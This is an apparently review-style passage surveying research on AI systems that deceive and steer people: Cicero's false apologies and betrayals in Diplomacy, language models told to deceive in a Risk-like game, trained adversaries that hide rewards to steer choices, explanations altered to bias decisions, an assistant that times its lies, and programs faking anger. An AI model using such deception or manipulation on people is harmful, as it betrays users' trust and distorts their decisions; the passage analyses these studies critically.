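The league results don't show how much the conversation helped. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 further games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. A comparison by country is more convincing. For every country, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did, though the difference was small for Italy.

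To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages. People's attempts to persuade other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's attempts to persuade people.

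These players knew they might be talking to a program, and by the end of a game they could usually identify it. Some of the gap may reflect distrust of programs rather than worse arguments. Cicero could have been more persuasive in the original league, where people didn't know they might be talking to a program.

The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Normal conversation and messages limited to game actions gave those three little or no advantage over random messages from old games. The better of the two added about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently than people do, but the result supports the view that Cicero won mainly through tactics.

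### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", but Wongkamjan and colleagues quote a newspaper that called it adept at trickery. Players in the 24 games marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, however, as they caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another.

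Wongkamjan and colleagues also used software to look for broken commitments, where players said they would make a move and then didn't. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flags were correct, so the rates are rough, but they don't suggest that Cicero broke its word more often than people did.

In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes two ways it misled players that a count of broken promises would not capture. When Cicero was about to betray someone, the filters rejected every honest message about its plan because sending one would help the victim, so Cicero said nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologise and claim not to have seen the other player's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero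 had already used it on them.

The excuse was false, since Cicero processed every message it received. But its planner represented only moves, not excuses, so Cicero probably did not calculate that a lie would be useful. According to Zijlstra, Cicero made the excuse because its language model had learned what people tend to write after a silence. "Largely honest" therefore fairly describes Cicero's promises about its moves, but leaves out its strategic silences and false apologies.

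Diplodocus could mislead people without words. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home territory, which is normally an act of war. It then repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units support that had no tactical purpose, which looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left a few weak points, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

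Zijlstra also recalls Diplodocus playing Germany, traditionally a land power, with a strong navy. This left Germany open to France, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in the German fleet. Zijlstra has since copied the program's habit of seizing easily defended regions, but finds the full German opening too risky, even though it might improve the average result. These are one player's memories of selected games, so they show that the tactics could work on experts but not how often they did.

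### Language models in a game of shifting alliances

Newer language models can plan and negotiate without a separate planner. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. As in Diplomacy, deals are not binding. Players can also send troops to strengthen an opponent.

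Forty students and staff from one university played a total of 82 games, with one person facing three language models in each. The six models used included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.2 and some weaker ones. Stronger models have since appeared. People won 41.5% of the games, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. Models playing other models from the same starting positions won 22.0% on average, but the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%, about as often as people did.

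People seemed to bargain harder than the models, accepting the first offer in 56.3% of negotiations compared with 67.6% for the average model, though this difference could be due to chance. They promised to send troops about 6 times per 100 deals, compared with 38 times for the models, which is a clearer difference. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the models 70.2%, which is not a reliable difference, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept significantly more, at 77.7%.

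To measure deception, O'Neill and colleagues compared the models' messages with the private reasons they wrote for their actions. By this measure, the average model deceived its partner in 20.2% of negotiations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31.2%. People did not write down their reasons, so the study doesn't show whether they lied more or less than the models. The measure also depends on the written reasons reflecting how the model chose its message.

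Lies about identity are easier to verify in social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, because the game records each player's secret role. But O'Neill and colleagues point out that those games assign players to teams at the start, so alliances can't form and break up freely. Some roles also require lying, which makes it harder to tell whether a model would choose to deceive.

In further games among models only, O'Neill and colleagues changed one player's instructions and compared its results with the usual win rate of 22.2%:

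| Change to one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Told to bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more military support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Negotiation mattered more here than among copies of Cicero. The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations containing deception from 21.1% to 83.0%. The instruction's success doesn't show that lying would work on people, who gave less away and walked out of negotiations sooner than the models did.

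In one game from the study, a model playing Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, and the two formed an alliance. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance to obtain more troops, and then won the game by betraying Blue. The researchers chose this game as an illustration and did not test whether feigned forgiveness improves a player's chances in general.

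## Laboratory experiments: systems trained to steer people's choices

For a poker or Diplomacy program, influencing other players matters only if it helps the program win. In some laboratory experiments, influencing people's choices is the entire aim. The tasks are far simpler than Diplomacy, so researchers can measure how much a system changed people's choices and often work out how. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed a general method for building such systems and tested it on people in three tasks.

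### From ordinary choices to a trained adversary

The method starts with records of people doing a task when nobody is trying to steer them. The researchers use these records to train a learner model, a neural network that stands in for people while another system trains against it. After each choice, the network receives the choice, its reward and whatever appears on the screen next. It updates a short list of numbers that summarises the history so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice. As with Maia, training raises the probability the network gives to the choices people made. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used such networks to study the decisions of people with depression or bipolar disorder.

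The researchers then train an adversary by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The adversary controls some part of the task, such as which choices earn a reward, and scores a point when the learner model responds in the desired way. The learner model doesn't change during this stage. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people.

Finally, new people do the task, which the adversary controls. The learner model now follows each person's choices instead of making its own, and it updates its summary after each one. The adversary uses this summary to decide what to do next. The system uses the same model for everyone but reacts to what each person has done so far.

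### Hiding rewards on the unwanted button

In the first task, people chose between two buttons 100 times. After each choice, they saw a smiling face if they had earned a reward and a sad face if not. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each button would give a reward. Its goal was to make people choose one button, the target, as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each button, so it couldn't reward only the target.

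Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the adversary had no effect. In simulations, the learner model chose the target 76.4% of the time.

The adversary could achieve this because people saw only the result of the button they pressed. If the reward was on the other button, they missed it without knowing, but it still counted toward that button's 25. If the adversary places all 25 of the non-target button's rewards on trials when the person is 90% likely to press the target, the person will find only 2.5 of them on average, while someone choosing at random would find 12.5.

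In one simulated game the researchers examined, the adversary began by placing a run of rewards on the target button. Once the learner model had settled on that button, the adversary started using up the other button's rewards. It also rewarded the target less often, which hardly weakened the learner's preference and saved rewards for later. When the learner switched to the other button, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back.

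In another game, the learner model tended to choose the unwanted button once, get no reward and return to the target button on the next trial. The adversary therefore placed a reward on the unwanted button just after each such choice, when the learner model was unlikely to choose it again.

### The wrong model of learning

To test how much the adversary depended on a good model of people, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another one against Q-learning, a standard algorithm. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of each button's value. After pressing a button, it changes that button's estimate by

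α · (reward − estimate),

where α sets how fast it learns, and it usually presses the button with the higher estimate. With α at 0.2, an estimate of 0.50 falls to 0.40 after one unrewarded press.

The researchers fitted a second learner model to 1,000 simulated Q-learners, trained an adversary against it, and then swapped the two adversaries. Dezfouli and colleagues report how often each learner model chose the target:

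| Adversary trained against | Tested on the model of people | Tested on the model of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The adversary trained against Q-learning thus lost about two-thirds of its effect above 50% when it faced the model of people. All four figures come from simulations, so they don't show how well that adversary would have steered real people. They do show that the tactics' success depended partly on how the learner reacts to rewards.

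*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) reports a similar loss in simulations of the same task. A fixed reward schedule designed for a Q-learning program made it choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule designed for CATIE, a different model of choice, made the program choose the target only 53% of the time, slightly less than the 55% from a simple rule of thumb that placed the target's rewards at the beginning and the other button's at the end. When the schedule could react to each choice, designing it for the wrong model cut the figure from 70% to 52%.

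### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

The second task tested self-control. In each of 350 trials, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar unless the shape meant "don't press". These stop signals made up a tenth of the trials. The adversary could choose when they appeared but not how many there were. People made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the timing, compared with 9.5 when the signals came at random.

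The adversary received no information about the person in this task. People more often fail to stop as the task goes on, so the adversary put more of the stop signals toward the end. It still spread them out, because a cluster of stop signals would put people on guard. The researchers tested 139 people and, in both conditions, excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result doesn't cover the least attentive participants.

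The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send any amount to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 232 people whose partner repaid at random. These people generally sent more after a generous repayment.

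One adversary, tested on 209 people, was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid well at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Repaying well costs little when the other person sends only a small amount. The amount sent is tripled, so if someone sends 4 units, the adversary receives 12, and returning 75% costs it 9. If the person then sends 16 units, it receives 48.

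This adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random, but a random partner is easy to beat because it gives back half the money on average, even in the last round, when repaying brings no benefit. The researchers didn't compare the adversary with a simple rule, such as repaying half for seven rounds and then nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the learner model added to its earnings.

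A second adversary, tested on 155 people, was trained to equalize both sides' total earnings, and it reduced the gap. When a person sent 10 units, for example, it returned about 30% of the resulting 30, leaving each side with roughly 20. It also repaid generously in early rounds when people sent very little, because a person who sends less than 5 units ends the round ahead whatever the adversary returns. The method can therefore steer people toward cooperation as well as exploit them.

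### A hand-written rule

Dan and Loewenstein's simulations accompanied the announcement of the Choice Engineering Competition, which used the same two-button task with 25 rewards for each button. Researchers submitted methods for allocating the rewards, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. The contest was meant to compare "choice engineering", which uses a quantitative model of how people choose, with "choice architecture", which uses general psychological principles.

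One entry, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), had no model of the learner. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes it as a rule based on people's liking for regularity. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, traces the idea to colleagues who tried earlier reward schedules and kept saying they had figured out the logic.

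RaCaS rewards presses of the target button in a pattern for people to discover. At first it rewards every second press, then every third, fourth and fifth, and the interval shrinks again after trial 60. The pattern stops if a person tries the other button and resumes only when they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded presses in a row, the pattern becomes easier.

RaCaS also hides the other button's rewards by placing them on trials when the target is due to give one too. A person who has learned the pattern therefore has a good reason to press the target. RaCaS leaves any remaining rewards until the end.

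The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Its designers had submitted two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%. People earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time earned 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the others.

The success of RaCaS doesn't prove that people were attracted to the pattern itself. The rule combined a regular pattern with hidden rewards, and the competition included no version that hid rewards the same way but gave the target's rewards irregularly. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty. People may also have stayed with the target simply because it had rewarded them more.

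### Why the accounts name different winners

Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE, which combines several tendencies, including following trends and repeating earlier choices. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) also concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that RaCaS beat every other entry.

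The competition had two tracks with separate winners. Entries in the static track fixed all the rewards in advance, while those in the dynamic track could react to each person's choices. RaCaS, a dynamic entry, had the highest score overall. According to *Behind RaCaS*, a different team won the static track. This account is consistent with the organisers' claim if the CATIE schedule won the static track and the claim concerns only that track.

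The static result was also closer than the university's account suggests. The RaCaS team had also entered a static schedule based on intuition. It scored about 64%, which *Behind RaCaS* says was not significantly different from the winning CATIE schedule's score. The university reported that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition, but it may have been comparing CATIE with the intuitive entries as a group.

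RaCaS beat the best static schedule, which was the same for everyone, by about five percentage points. The static schedule therefore achieved roughly three-quarters of RaCaS's effect above 50%. The remaining quarter may not come entirely from reacting to individuals, since the two entries also used different patterns of rewards.

The similar scores of RaCaS (69.8%) and the trained adversary (70%) do not establish that the two were equally effective. The task and the pay were the same, but Dezfouli and colleagues recruited their participants separately and did not enter their adversary in the competition. The two groups may have differed in attention or experience with such tasks. The effect size reported for RaCaS also implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If scores against the adversary varied as much, chance alone would give the difference between the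 two averages a margin of error of more than three points.

The figures do show that people can be steered in this task without a learner model. The RaCaS team relied on an insight into human psychology, but a designer with a learner model doesn't need a new insight for each task. The learner-model method also produced adversaries for the stop-signal task and the trust game, where a rule about patterns of rewards would have been no use.

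### Who can be steered

Averages hide large differences between people. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed the two-button and stop-signal tasks and classified 36% of people as resistant to the adversary. It used learner models with only four internal units, small enough for the researchers to see how a preference develops as the same event repeats. The point where the preference settles is called an attractor.

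In the two-button task, the attractor for unrewarded choices of one button moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that button again, the probability rose from 44% to 75%, so after a series of failures people would tend to stay with the button instead of being slightly inclined to switch. This fits the tactics Dezfouli and colleagues saw in simulations, where the adversary rewarded the target irregularly so that a few failures in a row seemed normal.

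George and colleagues also report that people's earlier behaviour predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. Resistant people had almost no preference between the options at the start. A system that could identify them in advance could target only the others, just as a chess program could set traps only for players likely to fall into them.

However, part of this correlation may result from how susceptibility is measured. Suppose susceptibility is how far a person's preference moves from its starting point, and the adversary brings everyone to about the same final preference. The people who started furthest away would then move the most, even if they were no easier to influence, and each extra unit of initial preference would reduce the movement by one unit. The reported reduction is 0.86. A better test would use the starting preference to predict how often people choose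 the target at the end.

The researchers propose using the same analysis to detect manipulation. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's records and look for attractors outside the normal range. Establishing that range requires records of people whom nobody was trying to steer, and these may not exist for many commercial services. An unusual attractor could also have an innocent cause, such as a real change in which option is more rewarding.

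### Steering through explanations

Someone who doesn't control the rewards may still control what people see. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. The four tasks were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased and whether a text was toxic. The system recommended an answer and scored how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it.

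For each task, Li and Yin fitted a learner model to the decisions of 42 to 80 people. The models predicted a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores, and were right 65% to 79% of the time. The researchers then searched for scores that would make people more likely to choose the decision the researchers had picked. They didn't change the recommendation and required the scores to add up in its favour, but the scores no longer had to reflect how the AI system had reached it. This is a simpler problem than the two-button task because each decision is separate, so the system doesn't have to plan ahead.

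Li and Yin altered explanation scores to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for instance, the altered scores pushed people to rate men as high earners and women as low earners. In each task, 65 to 92 people saw altered scores, while others saw scores from two standard explanation methods. Decisions were significantly more unfair with the altered scores in the income, reoffending and political bias tasks, with weaker evidence for the toxicity task. Li and Yin measured unfairness by the gaps between groups in false positives and in false negatives, and each task showed the effect on only one of these measures.

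People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the standard ones. This suggests they didn't notice anything wrong, although nobody saw the two kinds side by side. Li and Yin also used the method to help people, choosing scores that steered them toward the answer most likely to be correct. Accuracy improved in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

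### A teammate that lies selectively

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to trust. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to those who were right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score.

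A lie does damage only if people believe it, and each exposed lie makes the next one less credible. The assistant used a model of how trust changes to decide when to lie. When it lied, it endorsed a wrong answer given by the team's most accurate member, which made the lie more believable.

The researchers compared two models of trust. One was a neural network fitted to data from teams, and the other came from a psychological theory in which trust depends on the number of past successes and failures. The assistant that used the network significantly reduced scores in 13 teams. The assistant that used the theory did less harm, and its effect on 12 teams could have been due to chance. But the assistants also had somewhat different goals and planned over different periods, so the better model may not explain the whole difference.

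The experiment also had no comparison assistant that lied equally often but at random times, so some of the damage may have come from the number of wrong answers rather than their timing. The teams did learn to distrust the assistant, but only after losing points because of it. They could learn this because they saw the correct answer after every round, feedback that people who rely on an adviser in ordinary life often lack.

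### How far the results reach

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In both versions of the two-button task, people received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward. Under RaCaS, the people who divided their choices evenly earned only 3.4 cents more than the others. With so little to gain, people may settle on a button to save effort, and they might search harder for a better option if much more money were at stake. The experiments don't show whether higher stakes would weaken the effect.

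The adversary in the two-button task also had unusual power, because it set the reward for every choice and had access to everything the person had learned about the buttons. A chess program can't change the value of a queen, and a car seller can't stop a buyer from checking prices elsewhere. An app that hands out points or discounts is closer to the experiment, but its users can ask friends or leave. The trust game is a better guide to negotiation, because the adversary was one of the players and could influence the other only through its own repayments.

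None of the trained adversaries used language. They chose among a few actions, such as four ways to place rewards or five levels of repayment, and the learner model could predict the response to each. Sentences can vary in far more ways. Evidence suggests that words can steer people without a learner model. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a language model wrote explanations for correct and incorrect answers, and more than 200 people trusted both almost equally. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people were also susceptible to manipulation in conversation.

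### Learner models outside their data

A learner model is trained on people's responses to ordinary conditions, so it may predict poorly when an adversary creates unusual ones. The poker programs had the same problem when they led Orange into situations for which they had no data. In the trust game, for example, the learner model was trained on data from people whose partner repaid at random. Those records would rarely have included a partner that is generous for several rounds and then keeps everything, and people may react to such a partner with a suspicion that is missing from the training data.

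Dezfouli and colleagues call this extrapolation error and tried to limit it by using very small networks. The learner model had ten units in the two-button task and three in the trust game. A small network can't memorise as many chance patterns in its training data, so it is less likely to make wild predictions in new situations, but it may also miss people's real habits.

The adversaries did somewhat worse with people than in simulation in both tasks. In the two-button task, people chose the target 70% of the time and the learner model 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the data. Other possible causes are extrapolation error and the way they chose the adversary. They tried 18 training settings, measured the results at nine points during training, and kept the adversary that scored highest against the learner model.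 Picking the best of 162 candidates favours any that happen to exploit differences between the model and real people.

The gap was small in this case, perhaps because the adversary had few options. With two buttons and 25 rewards on each, even an unusual schedule consists mostly of short sequences that some people have already seen. A system that can produce any message could move much further from its data.

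Dezfouli and colleagues propose correcting the learner model in stages. Researchers would try the adversary on people, add their responses to the data, refit the model and train a new adversary. They would repeat this until people behave as intended. The team expects this to work in many cases but did not try it. Each round needs new participants, because people who have already played against one adversary may be more suspicious of the next.

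## Laboratory experiments: reading, showing and provoking emotion

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries controlled rewards and timing but had no information about how people felt. Reading, showing and provoking emotion are separate abilities. Noticing that a buyer is growing impatient helps a car seller only if it leads to a better offer. Pretending to be insulted by the buyer's offer can work even if the buyer stays calm. Trying to annoy the buyer works only if the buyer really becomes annoyed and makes worse decisions as a result.

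Experiments best support the claim that a system can gain an advantage by faking emotion, though mainly when people believe the emotion comes from a person. There is much less evidence that a system can gain an advantage by reading emotions, and almost none that a system has won more by making someone angry.

### What a face or a message reveals

Most software for reading faces sorts expressions into a few categories, such as happy, sad and angry. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence for this approach by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they are often angry without scowling and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong about the anger. Suppose a person is angry 10% of the time,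 and scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the others. Only a quarter of the scowls would then occur when the person was angry.

Even faces designed to be clear can be ambiguous. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2012), in *The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals*, showed people an animated face meant to express guilt. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated it 3.8 for guilt and 4.5 for sadness.

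However, an exploiter may not need to know what a person actually feels. If a scowl usually comes before a refusal, it is a useful warning, whether it reflects anger or concentration. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, automatic analysis of players' smiles gives some indication of who will cooperate.

In their survey of AI agents' behaviour, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models recognise emotions in text fairly accurately, including emotions that are only implied. RSI's *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution?* describes a more realistic test, a 2025 study in which students acted out 2,025 disputes over the sale of a basketball jersey. GPT-4o identified the emotions in their messages, and the researchers checked its answers against the students' own ratings of their frustration. In some cases, the emotions it found accounted for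 over 40% of the variation in how satisfied people were with the outcome, compared with about 5% in earlier research on negotiations.

That figure is for disputes that had already finished. Someone who has just lost an argument may sound angry because they lost, so their anger may partly be an effect of the outcome rather than a predictor of it. A system in the middle of a negotiation has to predict how the person will respond to its next offer.

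### A robot that adjusts its demands to a face

One system did better when it took facial expressions into account. In *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation*, Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan (2025) had 28 people bargain aloud with Nao, a humanoid robot, over how to divide a set of items. The robot used its camera to judge how people felt and its microphone only to find out what they said, so it ignored their tone of voice.

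While a person considers an offer, a neural network rates each camera image for five expressions: sad, happy, angry, neutral and surprised. The robot averages these ratings and combines them into a single score E, in which sadness and anger count as negative. It then sets a target for the value of its next offer to itself:

previous offer + a²E − (1 − a²)μD.

D measures how much the person has conceded recently, and μ sets how strongly the robot reciprocates. The number a measures how often the person changes tactics after the robot does. If a is 0.5, the person's face gets a quarter of the weight and their offers get the rest. A happy face makes the robot demand more, and an angry one makes it demand less. As the deadline approaches, a fixed schedule of concessions gradually takes over.

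People could exploit this rule by grimacing at offers they liked. Partly to prevent this, Keskin and colleagues made the robot give less weight to the facial expressions of someone whose bargaining doesn't respond to its own.

The robot scored higher and reached agreement sooner than a version that ignored faces. The two sides' combined score was also higher, and people were no less satisfied, so the robot didn't just take its extra profit from them. It isn't clear how much reading faces helped, because the robot also tracked how people responded to its tactics and adjusted its concessions to their bargaining style. A robot that used the same formula but received another person's expressions would have been a better comparison.

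### Computers that act angry

Research on computers that display emotions has a longer history. It began with Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), who found in *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. Participants thought the opponent was another person, but it was a program that followed a script.

In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) repeated the experiment with an opponent they described as a computer agent. Each of 150 students played a seller of mobile phones and bargained over the price, the warranty and the service contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100. The program made the same six offers to everyone. After a person's first, third and fifth offers,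 it showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in writing or on an animated face. The first angry message began, "This is a ridiculous offer".

Between their first and last offers, people gave up an average of 151 points to the angry program, 100 to the neutral one and 48 to the happy one. Only the difference between angry and happy was statistically significant. Written messages and faces had about the same effect.

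The averages leave out 24 people who reached a deal before the sixth round. The researchers assumed, as earlier studies had, that these people had not taken the task seriously. But at least eight of the 24 had seen the happy face, one of six conditions. If the happy face encouraged people to settle early, leaving out those who did could distort the comparison. The experiment also measured how far people lowered their demands, not how much the program would have earned.

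In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (2013), the same researchers, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, tested whether it matters who people think is showing the emotion. They ran the phone negotiation with 78 people and analysed the results of 72. They told some people that a computer program controlled the face on the screen and others that another participant did, but a program always controlled it. The table shows the average number of points people conceded.

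| What people believed they faced | Angry face | Neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program | 167 | 157 |
| Another person | 287 | 102 |

Showing anger gained 185 points when people thought the anger came from a person, but only about 10 when they knew it came from a program. Judging by the published figures, the difference is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, although no group had more than about 20 people. A companion experiment with the prisoner's dilemma gives weaker support. Friendly expressions raised cooperation by 18 percentage points when people thought they were playing a person and by 10 with a program, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

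Neither the 2011 nor the 2013 experiment showed a program winning significantly more with anger than with no emotion when participants knew it was a program, so the results do not necessarily conflict. De Melo and colleagues also suggest that some participants in the first experiment were unsure whether they faced a person or a program, because the program had a human name. Anger may therefore be most useful to a system that hides that it is a program, as Cicero did in its Diplomacy league.

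### What people infer from anger

Van Kleef and colleagues found that people used their opponent's emotion to estimate the opponent's limit. Suppose a buyer thinks that a car seller's limit, the lowest price the seller would accept, is equally likely to be $9,000 or $10,500. If offered $10,000, a seller with the lower limit would react angrily 30% of the time, and one with the higher limit 80% of the time. If the seller gets angry, the probability of the higher limit rises from 50% to 73%, so the buyer has a good reason to offer more.

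If the buyer knows that a program shows anger at every offer, the anger gives no information, so the estimate stays at 50%. This could explain why a program that showed anger won so little from people who knew it was a program. De Melo and colleagues also suggest that people make less effort to work out what a computer is thinking.

In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014), de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues extended the idea from limits to goals. Psychologists who study appraisal hold that an emotion depends on how an event affects someone's goals. An observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can reason backward to the goals, which the researchers call reverse appraisal. The same smile should then have different effects in different situations.

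In one experiment, 40 people each played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program whose moves always followed the same rule. One version smiled when both sides had cooperated and showed regret when it had exploited the person. People cooperated with it in 45% of rounds. The other version showed regret after mutual cooperation and smiled when it had exploited the person, and people cooperated with it in only 24% of rounds. Both versions used the same two expressions, so people can't simply have been catching the program's mood. In a further experiment, written statements such as "I like this outcome" had the same effect as the faces.

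*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* describes this reasoning mathematically, modeling how people combine a player's moves and expressions to judge how much that player cares about others' payoffs. A system with such a model could work out which expression would change a person's mind the most. But the programs in these experiments used emotional tactics without an opponent model, showing emotions on a fixed schedule or by a fixed rule.

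### When anger backfires

In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* (2014), Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch asked people to imagine that an earthquake had cut off their town. They had to divide medicine, water, food and money with another family, represented by a program with a cartoon face. The researchers counted an item as sacred to people who said they should not give it up no matter how great the benefits.

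In the first experiment, which analysed 300 people, those who held the medicine sacred conceded an average of 0.03 packages to an angry opponent and 0.40 to a sad one. The others conceded more to the angry opponent (0.48) than to the sad one (0.24). The second experiment used 72 students and added a neutral face. The table shows the average number of packages conceded for each kind of item.

| Kind of item | Angry face | Neutral face | Sad face |
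|---|---|---|---|
| Sacred to the participant | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Not sacred | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

For sacred items, anger was significantly less effective than sadness at winning concessions, but the difference between anger and a neutral face could be due to chance. Anger can therefore fail to win concessions, but there is only weak evidence that it reduces them. Nobody regarded money as sacred, so the finding may not apply to haggling over a price.

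Other conditions limit the tactic. Van Kleef and colleagues found that an opponent's anger made no difference when the opponent was conceding a lot, presumably because the generous offers had already revealed the opponent's limit. De Melo and colleagues cite evidence that anger works when it is directed at the offer but not at the person. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies in which anger was more effective against people who had poor alternatives to a deal. A buyer who can easily get the same car elsewhere has little reason to care about an angry seller's limit.

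An angry negotiator may also lose future business. In a 2012 experiment by de Melo and colleagues, 204 people imagined making an offer and then watched a program react. They rated their willingness to negotiate with it again at 4.3 out of 7 after it showed anger and 5.6 after it showed joy. But they also planned to concede 138 points after anger and only 52 after joy, so showing anger is more tempting to a seller who will never meet the buyer again.

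A player can also lose the advantage of seeming human by showing hostility. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018) found that people cooperated just as little with a supposed person as with a program when the player's emotions signalled an intention to compete.

### Making someone play worse

Tilt in poker is a familiar example of emotion making play worse. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (Smith, Levere and Kurtzman, 2009) examined records of experienced players and found that they typically became less cautious after losing a large pot. The researchers attributed this to the hope of winning the money back, which may involve little anger. A program could exploit the change without knowing the cause, for example by calling more bets from someone who has just lost heavily. The cause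 matters for a program designed to provoke tilt by other means, such as insults, because an insult does not give the opponent a loss to recover.

Losing streaks in online games are harder to interpret. A player who loses five games in a row may have played the fifth badly out of frustration, but tiredness could explain all five losses.

*The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* found a loose connection between players' feelings and their decisions. People played the prisoner's dilemma against an expressive program and reported their feelings after each round. The program's expressions strongly affected how they felt, while its previous moves strongly affected what they did. A system that upsets someone therefore may not change their next decision.

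Computers may also provoke people less than other humans do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. De Melo and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose after unfair offers from people but not after those from computers.

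Successfully provoking an opponent in a negotiation can hurt the side that does it. Dehghani and colleagues let participants choose faces to show their own feelings. Those who held the medicine sacred showed anger to the angry opponent 1.6 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for the others, and conceded much less medicine.

Keskin and colleagues report that, in an annual competition for programs that negotiate with people, some designers tried to manipulate the human players by having their programs provoke anger or friendliness. This doesn't establish that anyone became angry or made worse decisions. A convincing test would randomly assign poker players to a program that taunts them after a bad loss or to one that plays identically but silently, then compare how many chips they lose. No published experiment appears to have done this.

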